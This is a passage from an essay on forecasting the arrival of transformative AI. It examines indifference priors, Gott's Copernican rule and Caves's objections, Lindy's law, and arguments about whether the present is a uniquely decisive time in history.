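Probabilities must add up to one, but the total area under the curve 1/T is infinite. The area between 1 and 10 years is ln 10, or about 2.3, and it is the same for every other tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 years or a tenth of a year to a year. These ranges continue without end in both directions. Giving each range the same positive probability makes the total infinite, and giving each range zero makes the total zero. Statisticians call such a density improper. Equal probability for every future year is improper for the same reason, if the years never stop.

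Jaynes regarded this as a consequence of an idealisation. Perfect ignorance of scale would mean having no idea whether a wait was closer to a microsecond or to the age of the universe, and nobody is that ignorant about any practical problem. He recommended using the 1/T form over the range where we really are ignorant, with limits at both ends. This makes the probabilities add up to one, but requires someone to choose the limits.

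For AI, the choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If the longest possible wait is 1,000,000 years instead of 1,000, the log-uniform prior covers six tenfold ranges instead of three, and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 33% to about 17%. With an upper limit of a billion years it is 11%. Lowering the bottom of the range has the opposite effect:

| Range of possible waits | Equal over years | Equal over logarithm | Equal over rate |
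|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year to 1,000 years | 1% | 33% | 90% |
| 1 year to 1,000,000 years | 0.0009% | 17% | 90% |
| 1 day to 1,000 years | 1% | 64% | 99.97% |

Equal probability over years makes the forecast depend almost entirely on the upper limit set for the wait, while equal probability over rates makes it depend almost entirely on the lower limit. The log-uniform prior is sensitive to both limits, but less strongly. Under that prior, a forecaster who allows waits as short as a day gets a 46% chance of arrival within the first year, because each tenfold range of waits is equally probable and about two and a half of them lie between a day and a year.

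Raising the limit from a thousand years to a million halves the probability for the next ten years, even though few people have a firm view on which limit is right and the difference hardly matters for most planning purposes. A forecaster who reports 33% should therefore also report the limits and explain why they were chosen.

### Where the count begins

An older puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises shows a further weakness of scale invariance. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of water and wine, with at least 1 of each. How likely is it that at least half is water? A log-uniform prior over water's share of the total gives 27%, but one over the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the method fails here. It works when a quantity is multiplied or raised to a power, but converting a share to a ratio also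 requires subtraction. Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to this puzzle. He suspected that the question left so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries.

Waits for AI have the same problem, because a wait needs a starting date. If one forecaster counts from 2026 and another counts from the beginning of AI research in 1956, the second forecaster's waits are all 70 years longer. A prior that is log-uniform over one forecaster's waits is therefore not log-uniform over the other's.

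Suppose the second forecaster starts with a log-uniform prior over waits of 1 to 1,000 years from 1956. Seventy years have passed without transformative AI, so the remaining range is 70 to 1,000 years, and arrival in the next ten means a total wait of 70 to 80. The chance is

ln(80/70) / ln(1,000/70) ≈ 5%

The forecaster who counts from today gets 33%. Jaynes's argument doesn't settle which forecaster is right, because it holds only when the zero point is already known. Jaynes himself noted that his rule suits a positive quantity only if nothing but its scale is unknown.

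Starting in 1956 uses the evidence from the seventy years since. Starting from today ignores that evidence, and would have given 33% for the next ten years in 1956, 1986 or any other year. But the count could also start with the first electronic computers, or in 2012, when deep learning took off, and each would give a different number.

### Counting outcomes

A cruder use of indifference assigns equal probability to arrival and non-arrival by a given date. It gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and also a 50% chance of arriving within a century, which leaves no probability for the 99 years in between.

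Martin Gardner made the same point about life on Saturn's moon Titan, in a passage quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Principle of indifference*. Someone with no information gives life on Titan a probability of one half. They also give one half to simple plants and one half to one-celled animals. If the two are independent, the chance that Titan has neither is one quarter, so the chance of life is now at least three quarters. The person has answered more questions but learned nothing about Titan. *What makes a probability question well defined part ii* points out that the mistake is obvious with a die, because six faces cannot each have a 50% chance.

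Giving every outcome equal probability produces different answers depending on how people divide the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are that transformative AI arrives by 2050 and that it doesn't, the probability of arrival is 50%. An optimist might divide arrival into three outcomes: arrival through more computing power, through a new idea and through copying the brain. Arrival then covers three of the four outcomes, so its probability is 75%. A pessimist could keep arrival as one outcome and divide non-arrival into a ban, a war and a problem that proves too hard, which lowers the probability of arrival to 25%.

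One proposed remedy is to give equal probability to each outcome in the finest division available. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a course text from the University of Pittsburgh, tests this on a pair of coins in a frame. If the outcomes are two heads, two tails and one of each, the mixed pair gets one third. If the mixed pair is split by which coin shows heads, it gets one half in total, as it would if somebody had tossed the coins. But a collector may have framed them, probably to show both sides, which would make the mixed pair very likely. In many other cases, including time, there is no finest division, since years can be cut into months, months into days, and so on. However short the intervals, we still have to choose between equal lengths of time and equal steps of its logarithm.

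### A share for "never"

All the figures so far assume that transformative AI will arrive eventually. It might not, and the probability of "never" under indifference depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are "never" and "some day", "never" gets 50%. If they are "never" and each of 1,000 possible years, "never" gets about 0.1%.

The choice also affects near dates. Reserving half of the probability for "never" and spreading the rest log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000 years gives a 17% chance of arrival within ten years. Spreading all of it log-uniformly from 1 to 1 million years gives the same chance. For someone planning the next decade, a wait of 100,000 years is much the same as no arrival at all.

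A small probability on "never" also grows as time passes without arrival. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on "never" and spreads the other 90% log-uniformly over 1 to 1,000 years, so each tenfold range gets 30%. A century without arrival rules out the first two ranges. That leaves 30% for the last range and 10% for "never", so the probability of "never" rises to 25%. If the forecaster had given "never" zero probability, it would have stayed at zero however long the wait.

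Jaynes's method leads to a more extreme result. He considered an experiment that may or may not be able to succeed at all, such as dissolving an unknown compound in water. After seeing one sample dissolve, a chemist concludes that the rest will too. The prior Jaynes derived for this kind of ignorance puts great weight on success rates close to 0 and close to 1. This works for the chemist, but if every trial so far has failed, even if there has been only one, the probability concentrates on a success rate of zero. If each year of AI research counts as a trial, a forecaster using this prior in 1957 would have concluded that success was impossible. Laplace's older prior, which gives every success rate equal probability, avoids this by assuming that success is possible, though Davidson finds severe problems with using it for AGI.

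A forecaster would do better to consider the ways AI might never arrive, and weigh the evidence on each, than to count outcomes. AI could prove impossible, but Deutsch's argument that a computer can in principle simulate a brain is a good reason to think it isn't. People could also stop trying to build it, or civilisation could collapse first.

### What philosophers have tried to save

Several philosophers have recently defended the principle of indifference. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View*, argues from the idea that the more possible outcomes there are, the less confident someone should be in any one of them. Others, listed in Eva's *Principles of Indifference*, appeal to accuracy or risk aversion. A bet illustrates the argument from risk. Someone who divides their money evenly among ten horses is sure to have a tenth of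 it on the winner, while any other division risks putting less on the winner.

These arguments are persuasive when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, as with a die, where they justify giving each face a probability of one sixth. They don't help with the wait for AI, because there is no agreed list. A cautious bettor could spread money evenly over years or evenly over tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 years and 10 to 100 years, and the resulting bets would be very different.

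Even with an agreed list of possibilities, indifference can clash with what people know about chances. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow 2023) argues that if chances are something more than the pattern of what actually happens, nobody can both spread belief evenly over all possibilities and match their beliefs to the chances. To illustrate, suppose that AI's hazard rate is either 2% or 10% a year, and that AI either arrives this year or does not. A forecaster who gave each of the four combinations a 25% probability would, after learning that the hazard rate was 2%, still give AI a 50% chance of arriving this year. The forecaster can give the two hazard rates equal probability, but must then set the probability of arrival under each rate equal to that rate.

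Giving each description equal weight and averaging the results does not resolve the clash between them, because there is no complete list of descriptions to average over. The three AI forecasts average 41%. A fourth forecast that gives equal probability to every value of the square root of the wait yields 7%, and including it lowers the average to 33%. Shackel considers a general form of this approach, which he calls meta-indifference, and concludes that it fails.

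Liu (2024) argues in *How to be indifferent* that the clash is one instance of a general dispute over whether the same evidence can support more than one rational set of beliefs. Permissivists think it sometimes can, while their opponents think it always supports exactly one. Liu offers each side a defence of the principle, modelled on arguments that side already accepts. The permissive defence would presumably mean that forecasts of 1%, 33% and 90% could all be reasonable, so the principle would survive but no longer settle any disagreement about AI. On the opposing view there is a single right answer, but forecasters still need a way to find it.

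Eva drops numerical probabilities and first considers John Norton's proposal to be equally confident in every outcome on every list, which is part of Norton's view that ignorance is not a probability. In the cube factory, someone who followed this proposal would be equally confident that a face measures between 1 and 2 square feet and that it measures between 1 and 4. They would then refuse to pay even a penny to swap a million-dollar bet on the narrower range for the same bet on the wider one, which Eva considers plainly irrational. He proposes instead that people without evidence should not compare the outcomes. They can still be more confident in the wider range, because it contains the narrower one.

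Evidence can then add comparisons. Eva imagines a stranger who comes from France, Britain or Ireland. Someone who has no idea which country it is may still judge "Irish and likes rugby" more plausible than "French and likes rugby", because they know how popular rugby is in Ireland. If they learn that the stranger likes rugby, they should become more confident that the stranger comes from Ireland than from France.

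Eva's version is consistent, but without evidence it supports very few judgements. A forecaster could be more confident that AI will arrive within twenty years than within ten, because arrival within ten years implies arrival within twenty. But they could not say whether arrival within ten years is more likely than a longer wait, or even that arrival in 2031 is less likely than arrival in some year other than 2031. That is hard to reconcile with Wilcox's idea that confidence in each outcome should shrink as the number of outcomes grows.

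## Predicting how long a wait will last from how long it has lasted

A forecaster who knows nothing else about AI research still knows roughly how long it has gone on without producing transformative AI. J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, devised a rule for making a forecast from this kind of information. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000), a physicist and the rule's most persistent critic, quotes Gott's account of how he came up with it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He was there only because he happened to be travelling in Europe, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random point in the wall's life. That gave him a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. If the wall was a quarter of the way through its life, it would last another three times its current age, and if it was three quarters of the way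 through, it would last another third of its current age. Gott therefore told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

### Gott's rule

The general rule takes only a few steps. Let T be the total life of some process and t its age when somebody observes it. If the observer arrives at a random moment, every value of t/T between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so for any X in that range

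P(t ≤ XT) = X

When t is at most XT, the total life T is at least t/X, and the time remaining is at least (1/X − 1) × t. Call the number in brackets Y. Then X equals 1/(1 + Y), and

P(time remaining ≥ Y × t) = 1/(1 + Y)

So a process has a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted, and a 25% chance of continuing for at least three times that long. For forecasts with a date, it is easier to use the probability that a process that has lasted t years will end within the next s years, which is s/(t + s).

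This reasoning assumes a temporal Copernican principle. Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, and Gott similarly assumes that an observer does not see a process at a special moment in its duration.

Gott published the rule in *Nature* in May 1993, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He used the middle 95% of a process's life instead of the middle half because scientists usually want 95% confidence. The time remaining then lies between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. For our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

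On the day the paper appeared, Gott found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in the *New Yorker* and called each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. Gott (2007) reported in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had since closed, all within the predicted limits. *Marisol* had run for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. He also followed the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Of the 312 cases he counted as decided, 295 (94.55%) fell within the limits.

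The limits are very wide, though. For *Cats* they ran from 100 days to 415 years.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a close relative of Gott's rule. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about people discussing comedians' careers at Lindy's, a delicatessen. In its usual loose form, the law is that something will go on for about as long as it already has. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) points out that people mean at least two incompatible things by this.

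In the median version, the time remaining has a 50% chance of exceeding the age. If this holds at every age, something that has lasted t₀ years has probability t₀/t of reaching a total life of t years. For example, it has a one in three chance of reaching three times its present age. This formula describes a Pareto distribution and is exactly Gott's rule.

Mandelbrot himself wrote "on the average", which gives the mean version. If the average time remaining always equals the age, the probability of reaching a total life of t years is (t₀/t)², which falls much faster. For a wait that has already lasted 70 years, as AI research has if the count starts in 1956, the two versions give:

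| Version | Median time remaining | Mean time remaining | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 years | infinite | 12.5% |
| Mean | 29 years | 70 years | 23% |

In the median version, the mean wait is infinite because extremely long waits are just common enough to raise the average without limit. Anyone who quotes Lindy's law should therefore say which version they mean. From here on, "Lindy's law" refers to the median version.

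Under Lindy's law, the hazard rate is one divided by the age, so after 70 years it is about 1.4% a year and still falling. Ord describes several ways this could happen. The thing may grow sturdier, like an institution that learns from its crises. A mixed population may lose its fragile members first, so that the old buildings still standing are mostly well built. Or the hazard may be constant but unknown, and uncertainty about it alone produces nearly the same curve.

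### Caves's objection

Caves accepts the first part of Gott's reasoning, that someone who comes across a process without learning its age is as likely to find it in the first half of its life as in the second. For example, about half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives. But we can't use this to predict how much longer any of them will live without knowing their age, because Gott's method multiplies the current age to estimate the time remaining.

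Once we know how old something is, the right comparison is with other things of that age. Caves imagines a fan who tells the 60-year-old in the next seat that he has a 50% chance of living to 120. The fan is applying a fact about the whole crowd to 60-year-olds, for whom it is false.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, sets out what the fan should do instead. Start with a prior over total life, strike out every life shorter than the present age, and scale up what is left until it adds to one. If S is the survival function of the prior, the probability that a process of age t lasts at least Y × t longer is

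S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

This equals 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which requires a prior density over total life T proportional to 1/T². Such a density has no characteristic time scale. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is a sensible predictor only when nobody can identify any time scale in the process.

Gott derived his rule from a different prior, the log-uniform one, with density 1/T. He then multiplied by another 1/T because a longer life contains more moments at which an observer might have arrived, which makes any one age less likely. The product is the 1/T² in his rule. Caves objects that an observer who arrives at a random time is also more likely to find a long process under way than a short one, just as a show that runs for ten years is open on ten times as many nights as a show that runs for one. Accounting for this multiplies the density by T, which cancels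 Gott's extra factor and leaves the original prior, restricted to durations longer than the current age. For AI, a log-uniform prior over waits of up to 1,000 years from 1956 gives a chance of about 5% for the next ten years under Caves's method, while Gott's rule gives 12.5%.

Gott's answer relies on a puzzle by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. With a log-uniform prior over the number of trams, there is an even chance that the town has 200 or more. Now suppose the town is the traveller's home town. Most people live in larger-than-average towns, so Caves's correction ought to apply. Gott replies that someone who has no idea how big towns are in general will be equally ignorant after making the correction, so the log-uniform prior is still the right one.

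Caves grants that Gott's rule follows if the prior is log-uniform *after* the forecaster has learned that the process is under way. They disagree about whether anyone is ever that ignorant of the time scale. Gott thinks the things he studies have a time scale but that he doesn't know it, while Caves thinks it is usually easy to find. In 1993 *Nature* was 123 years old, and Gott's rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves tried a constant hazard of one in 60 a year, roughly the scale of a human lifetime, and got 13%. He also tried a compromise in which a long record counts in a journal's favour, but less than it does for Gott, and got about 31%. He doesn't insist on either number, but they show how much difference a rough idea of the scale can make.

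### Six dogs and two baseball teams

In December 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet. He had collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and six were more than ten years old. He would bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000, with an 11% chance of losing money. Gott answered, "I don't do bets." When Caves checked in mid-2008, all six dogs had died, and he would have won $6,000.

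Gott disliked gambling, but his better reason for refusing the bet was that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected the 95% limits to be right for at least 22 of the 24. This is a fair reply to Caves's selection of dogs, but the rule is much less interesting with that restriction. Gott adds that the rule should also work for the reader's own dog, which is unlikely to be special. But the owner of a 13-year-old dog knows everything that Caves knew when he chose his six dogs. The rule gives that dog an even chance of reaching 26, although the record Gott cites is 29.4.

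In 1996 Gott applied his rule to baseball, predicting with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917, would next win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, which he counts as a success. Caves points out that the rule implied only a 10% chance of a win by then, whereas the chance would have been 26% if every club were equally likely to win each year. In 2008 Caves considered the Chicago Cubs, who had last won in 1908. Gott's rule implied an even chance that they would wait at least another 99 years. Caves found this hard to believe, because players, managers and owners all turn over much faster than that.

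The Cubs won in 2016. Their chance of winning within those nine seasons was about 8% under Gott's rule and 26% if all 30 clubs had equal chances. The two titles together favour equal chances over Gott's rule by a Bayes factor of about eight. Two teams are a small sample, but the result is what Caves would expect where the time scale is known.

### Why the shows came out right

The rule did well on shows and politicians, even though it does badly on old dogs. According to Ord, 42 of the 44 shows had closed by 2016, and none of the predictions had missed. To explain how the rule can do both, Ord imagines someone who estimates every person's remaining life once a year and always guesses that it equals the person's age. Half of these guesses will be too low and half too high, however long people live, because everybody spends half of their life in its first half. A guess of two more years for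 a two-year-old and a guess of 90 more for a 90-year-old are both absurd, but they err in opposite directions.

Guesses of this kind are calibrated, meaning they err equally often in each direction, but they are not accurate. Gott's counts of shows and leaders test only calibration, so they would probably have come out well even if the rule were useless for a show of known age. Gott calculated that his 95% limits would hold for 96% of the people alive in 1993, but that doesn't make his rule a good way to estimate a 90-year-old's life expectancy. A forecaster of transformative AI has one wait to predict, at a known age, so calibration over many waits is little help.

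Part of Gott's idea survives these objections. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) concedes that some details of his argument fail, but defends what it calls the crucial insight, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. In the paper's example, which Gott quotes, an astronaut lands on a planet of erupting geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. The astronaut should expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago.

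That seems right, and Caves's compromise for *Nature* has the same feature. But any hazard rate that falls with age will produce that feature. The geysers don't support the specific figure people use when they apply the rule to AI, a 50% chance of lasting as long again. The blog post *Against the Copernicans* (2007) makes a similar complaint about all attempts "to get precise probabilities from very little data".

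### Counting from 1843, 1956 or 2017

At the end of 2026, Gott's rule gives very different forecasts for transformative AI depending on when the wait began:

| Start of the count | Wait so far | Chance of an end within ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine | 183 years | 5% | 2209 |
| 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research | 70 years | 12.5% | 2096 |
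| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 years | 42% | 2040 |
| 2017, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models | 9 years | 53% | 2035 |

The table shows the chance that the wait ends, which is somewhat higher than the chance that transformative AI arrives. Gott counts a process as over when it stops or when nobody is left to observe it, so a ban or a catastrophe would also end the wait.

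The rule concerns the life of a single process, so the count should begin when that process began. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considers the time people have spent trying to develop AGI. By that measure, 1843 is too early, because Lovelace was writing about a calculating engine that nobody had built, and no research effort followed for about a century. A better start is 1956 or a few years earlier, and moving it back to 1950 lowers the ten-year probability only from 12.5% to 11.6%.

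Starting the count in 2017 requires a different kind of argument, because the transformer was one step in an effort already some sixty years old. A forecaster who starts there has to believe that transformers began a new process, the one that will lead to transformative AI. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about how to build such AI, and someone who can defend it does not need to reason from ignorance.

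Even if we count the wait from 1956, 2026 may not be a random moment in it. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Most people who ask about transformative AI today do so because AI has recently become much more capable. If interest tends to rise shortly before arrival, the rule will give dates that are too late. But interest was also high in the 1960s, when arrival was not close, so it is unclear how much to correct for this.

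A cautious forecaster could quote Gott's 95% limits instead of the ten-year figure. If the wait is counted from 1956, those limits run from late 2028 to about the year 4756. Few people would dispute that range, but it is too wide to plan by.

### Counting research instead of years

The choice of starting date would matter less if the forecaster measured the wait in research done rather than in years. Most AI researchers who have ever worked are working now or worked recently. A person picked at random from everyone who works on AI before it succeeds is therefore likely to work near the end. (With births in place of researchers, the same step leads to the doomsday argument about human extinction.)

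Suppose that the total amount of research ever done doubles every five years. Gott's rule gives an even chance that the research still needed is no more than the research done so far, and the field will complete that much in the next five years. Ten years bring two doublings, which multiply the total by four, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 75%. The general formula for the probability that AI has still not arrived after s more years, with a doubling time of d years, is

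S(s) = 2^(−s/d)

This hazard stays constant for as long as the growth continues, at about 13% a year if the doubling time is five years. The starting date barely affects the result, because the early decades contributed so little of the total, and this is an advantage over counting years. The method also fits the common-sense view that a year in which many thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do.

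The drawback is that the forecast, like any with a constant hazard, does not adjust for the years that have passed without transformative AI. With the same doubling time, the method gave an even chance of arrival by 2020 when applied in 2015, and in 2026 it gives an even chance by 2031.

The result also depends on what the forecaster counts. If the forecaster counts researchers, and their number doubles every ten years, the chance of arrival within ten years is 50%. Counting computing power instead, if it doubles every year, gives a 50% chance of arrival within one year. The principle of indifference had the same problem with years and rates of progress. To choose a unit, we need to know whether researchers, computing power or time limits progress.

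### Forecasting when we will know

Benja Fallenstein, an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Alex Mennen of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Predicting AGI* (2013). The paper uses a Lindy-like curve to forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI, rather than when AGI will arrive. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New Paper*, quotes their comparison to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

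Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when we will stop being so ignorant about how far away AGI is. This is a clever choice of event, because the length of that ignorance so far is about the only number available. They use a Pareto distribution for the time until it ends and offer three justifications. The first is dimensional analysis. If the only length of time a forecaster knows is how long the wait has lasted, any forecast has to be a multiple of it. The second comes from the mathematics of stable distributions, and the third from assuming a constant but unknown hazard rate.

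They conclude that a Pareto curve calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed curve with the same median. In 2013 AI research was 57 years old, counted from 1956. Under Lindy's law, the median time remaining was therefore another 57 years, until 2070, but there was a 15% chance that the wait would end within ten years. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of, for example, 20 years puts that chance at about 1%.

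Events since then raise a doubt about whether people would get as much warning of AGI as Fallenstein and Mennen's runway analogy implies. By September 2026, people were arguing over whether AGI had already arrived, though they had never agreed beforehand on how much progress was left. This suggests that AGI could arrive without people first recognizing that it was close.

### Two arguments from progress

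The predictions so far have been about how long the absence of transformative AI will continue. In May 2026, Scott Alexander instead applied Lindy's law to how long AI progress will continue.

Alexander's first argument, on Astral Codex Ten, concerns the trend toward greater capabilities as developers build larger models. Some people expect this trend to flatten soon, as a team from Wharton wrongly did early in the year. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, although he admits that the date is somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster who regards AI as a complete mystery should then expect about seven more years of it, with a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two. Alexander introduces the law as a claim about the average, but the 22% comes from the median version, and the mean version would give 40%. Counting from 2017, which he also mentions, lowers the 22% to 18%.

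His second argument, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think AGI must be far off because language models can never become AGI. Alexander grants the premise for the sake of argument and asks how long a new paradigm would take. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine years for the next advance of that size and a 25% chance that it comes within three. If AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within about five.

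He suspects the real waits are shorter. New ideas may get harder to find, but fields also attract more researchers over time, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems can increasingly do some of the research. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power is now in place for the next advance.

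This is a good answer to anyone who infers "not for decades" from "we need a new paradigm". Bouchard relied on a similar inference. The 25% is much less certain. It is the chance that *some* paradigm of the right size appears, but the field might need a particular one, or several. It also depends on which past advances one judges large enough to count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes models that reason step by step before answering, which he dates to 2024. If that was as big an advance as the transformer, the count restarts and the median wait is only two years. The same list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer networks of 1967 and modern deep learning, and one of seven years between deep learning and the transformer. Those gaps give a forecaster some information about the time scale, and Caves would tell them to use it.

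### Why the same law points both ways

Lindy's law lengthens the expected wait for transformative AI with every year that passes without it. But the law can also be applied to AI's progress, and each year of progress then makes the trend look more durable, which should bring transformative AI sooner.

A forecaster might think that five more years of the present trend would be enough to produce transformative AI. The trend, counted from 2019, has a 7/12 chance (58%) of lasting that long, but the wait for transformative AI, counted from 1956, has only a 5/75 chance (about 7%) of ending within five years. If five years pass with the trend unbroken and still no transformative AI, the chance that the trend lasts another five years rises to 71%, while the median remaining wait grows from 70 years to 75.

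Neither calculation contains a mistake, but they use different facts. The 7% would be the same if AI systems had not improved at all since 1956. The 58% takes progress into account, but it assumes that five more years of progress would be enough to produce transformative AI, and Lindy's law cannot establish that. A trend may run for decades without reaching a particular level, if the level is high enough. A forecaster who argues from the trend therefore needs an opinion about how capable a system must be to transform the world, and so is not treating AI as a complete mystery.

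People can also study the trend's time scale. According to Alexander, forecasters who model AI progress in detail think that developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and that what happens afterwards depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. Lindy's law, by contrast, gives the trend a one-in-five chance of continuing for another 28 years. By Caves's test, a forecaster who knows how fast data centres can grow should rely on that knowledge first. The seventy-year wait for transformative AI is harder to model, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how much work it takes to build.

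## Is it improbable that we live at the decisive moment in history?

Gott applied his temporal Copernican principle to one process at a time, but other writers apply a similar principle to human history as a whole. They argue that, of all the generations that will ever live, ours is unlikely to be the one that sees the decisive event. If they are right, transformative AI in our lifetimes is improbable before we consider any evidence about AI systems.

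### One lifetime in 300,000 years

Freddie deBoer's 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle* makes this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to bring about the most consequential revolution ever. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer conservatively assumes they will last another 50,000. Harari will live for about 100 years at best. If the most important period is equally likely to fall anywhere in those 300,000 years, the chance that it overlaps with Harari's life is 100 in 300,000, or 0.033%. (DeBoer wrote ".33%", which is ten times too high and understates his case.) He concludes that anyone who places the decisive moment in our own time needs extraordinary evidence, especially since people tend to overrate the importance of their own era.

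Large errors in the two lengths of time would do little harm to the argument. If humanity lasted a million years, the figure would fall to 0.01%. The argument depends more on the assumption that every period has an equal chance of containing the decisive event, which deBoer does not defend. Under that assumption, a century with eight billion people and computers is no more likely to contain it than a century of the last ice age. He treats the share of all people who have ever lived who are alive today, about 7%, as small, but it is about 200 times his headline figure. He also denies that recent technology sets our time apart, arguing that growth fell steeply about 50 years ago.

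DeBoer also moves between "the most important period" and "a particularly important period", but many periods can be particularly important. To count as transformative, AI has to have as much impact as the industrial revolution, which is a much weaker requirement than having more impact than anything before or after it.

### Years, people or progress

Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had named among the offenders, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right way to spread an event over history depends on the kind of event. Asteroids strike regardless of who is alive, so the largest strike in human history has a 0.03% chance of falling within a given lifetime. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so the chance that this person is alive now is about 7%. For the greatest invention, Alexander asks how much of all economic and technological progress took place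 during deBoer's life:

| What the event is spread over | Share within one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People | about 7% |
| World output | 66% |
| World output, logarithmic | 20% |
| Productivity | 35% |
| Productivity, logarithmic | 15% |

World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion in that time. The logarithmic rows count every doubling equally, so a slightly better tractor does not outweigh the invention of farming just because it adds more bushels. People who say that progress has slowed usually cite productivity, so the last two rows already allow for deBoer's complaint. Alexander uses 15% for the largest advance so far. If the agricultural revolution was as big a change as the industrial revolution, such changes have happened twice, so he doubles the figure to about 30% for another one in our lifetime.

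That is probably a little high. One tripling of output can be 20% of all logarithmic growth only if the economy has tripled five times. Five triplings multiply output by 243, which takes the count back to around 1500. One of Alexander's two events is the agricultural revolution, so the count should start no later than the beginning of farming. Since then, population has grown from perhaps 5 million to 8 billion and income per person has risen more than tenfold, which makes about nine triplings. DeBoer's lifetime then accounts for about 11% of the growth, and the chance of another revolution is nearer 20% than 30%. Either estimate covers any change of that size, whether or not AI causes it.

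The harder problem is that Alexander may have chosen his unit with hindsight. Both earlier revolutions began within the last 12,000 years. If such events were spread evenly over 250,000 years, the chance of both falling in that period would be about 1 in 430. If they were spread evenly over births, it would be about 85%, because more than nine in ten people were born after farming began. These figures overstate the case for counting by people rather than years, because farming is the reason so many people were born afterwards. The problem is worse for counting by output, because economists identify an industrial revolution by its rapid growth.

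A forecaster also needs to know how much growth the coming lifetime will bring, which nobody can infer from the past. In 1700, the world economy was growing by about a fifth per century. Someone who used Alexander's method then would have estimated about a 4% chance that a change as big as farming would come in the next hundred years, the period in which the industrial revolution began.

Alexander's unit is still much better than deBoer's. Invention takes people, earlier inventions to build on, and wealth to support the inventors while they work, so there is good reason to expect more inventions from a century that has a lot of all three. But this reasoning relies on knowledge of how technology develops, and deBoer's argument was supposed to work without any such knowledge.

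Alexander adds that strong evidence can quickly override even a very low prior. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should immediately abandon that estimate. DeBoer could reply that nobody has a motive to imagine the Hollywood sign, whereas people in every age have wanted to believe their own time was special.

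### A million centuries

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill developed that reply more carefully in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He defines the most influential time as the one when someone who cares about the very long-term future would most want an extra unit of resources spent directly on doing good rather than invested for later. Influence depends on what people know as well as on what is happening, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but had no way of knowing it, does not count as influential.

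To set a rough prior, MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until the last stars have formed. That chance alone gives an expected future of a million centuries, so if each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a one in a million chance. If the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of history, the chance rises to one in 100,000. Raising it further to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

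MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is fantastically improbable, yet nobody doubts their eyes when they see one. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the likeliest explanation is that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, if we seem to live at the most influential time ever, the likeliest explanation may be that we are reasoning badly. In a later version MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Qin ruler, who urged him to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did unify China, so Li Si was wrong about its rank in history but not about its importance.)

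If one century in a hundred would have looked decisive to the people living in it, then the fact that ours looks decisive gives a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to at most one in 1,000. MacAskill's final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

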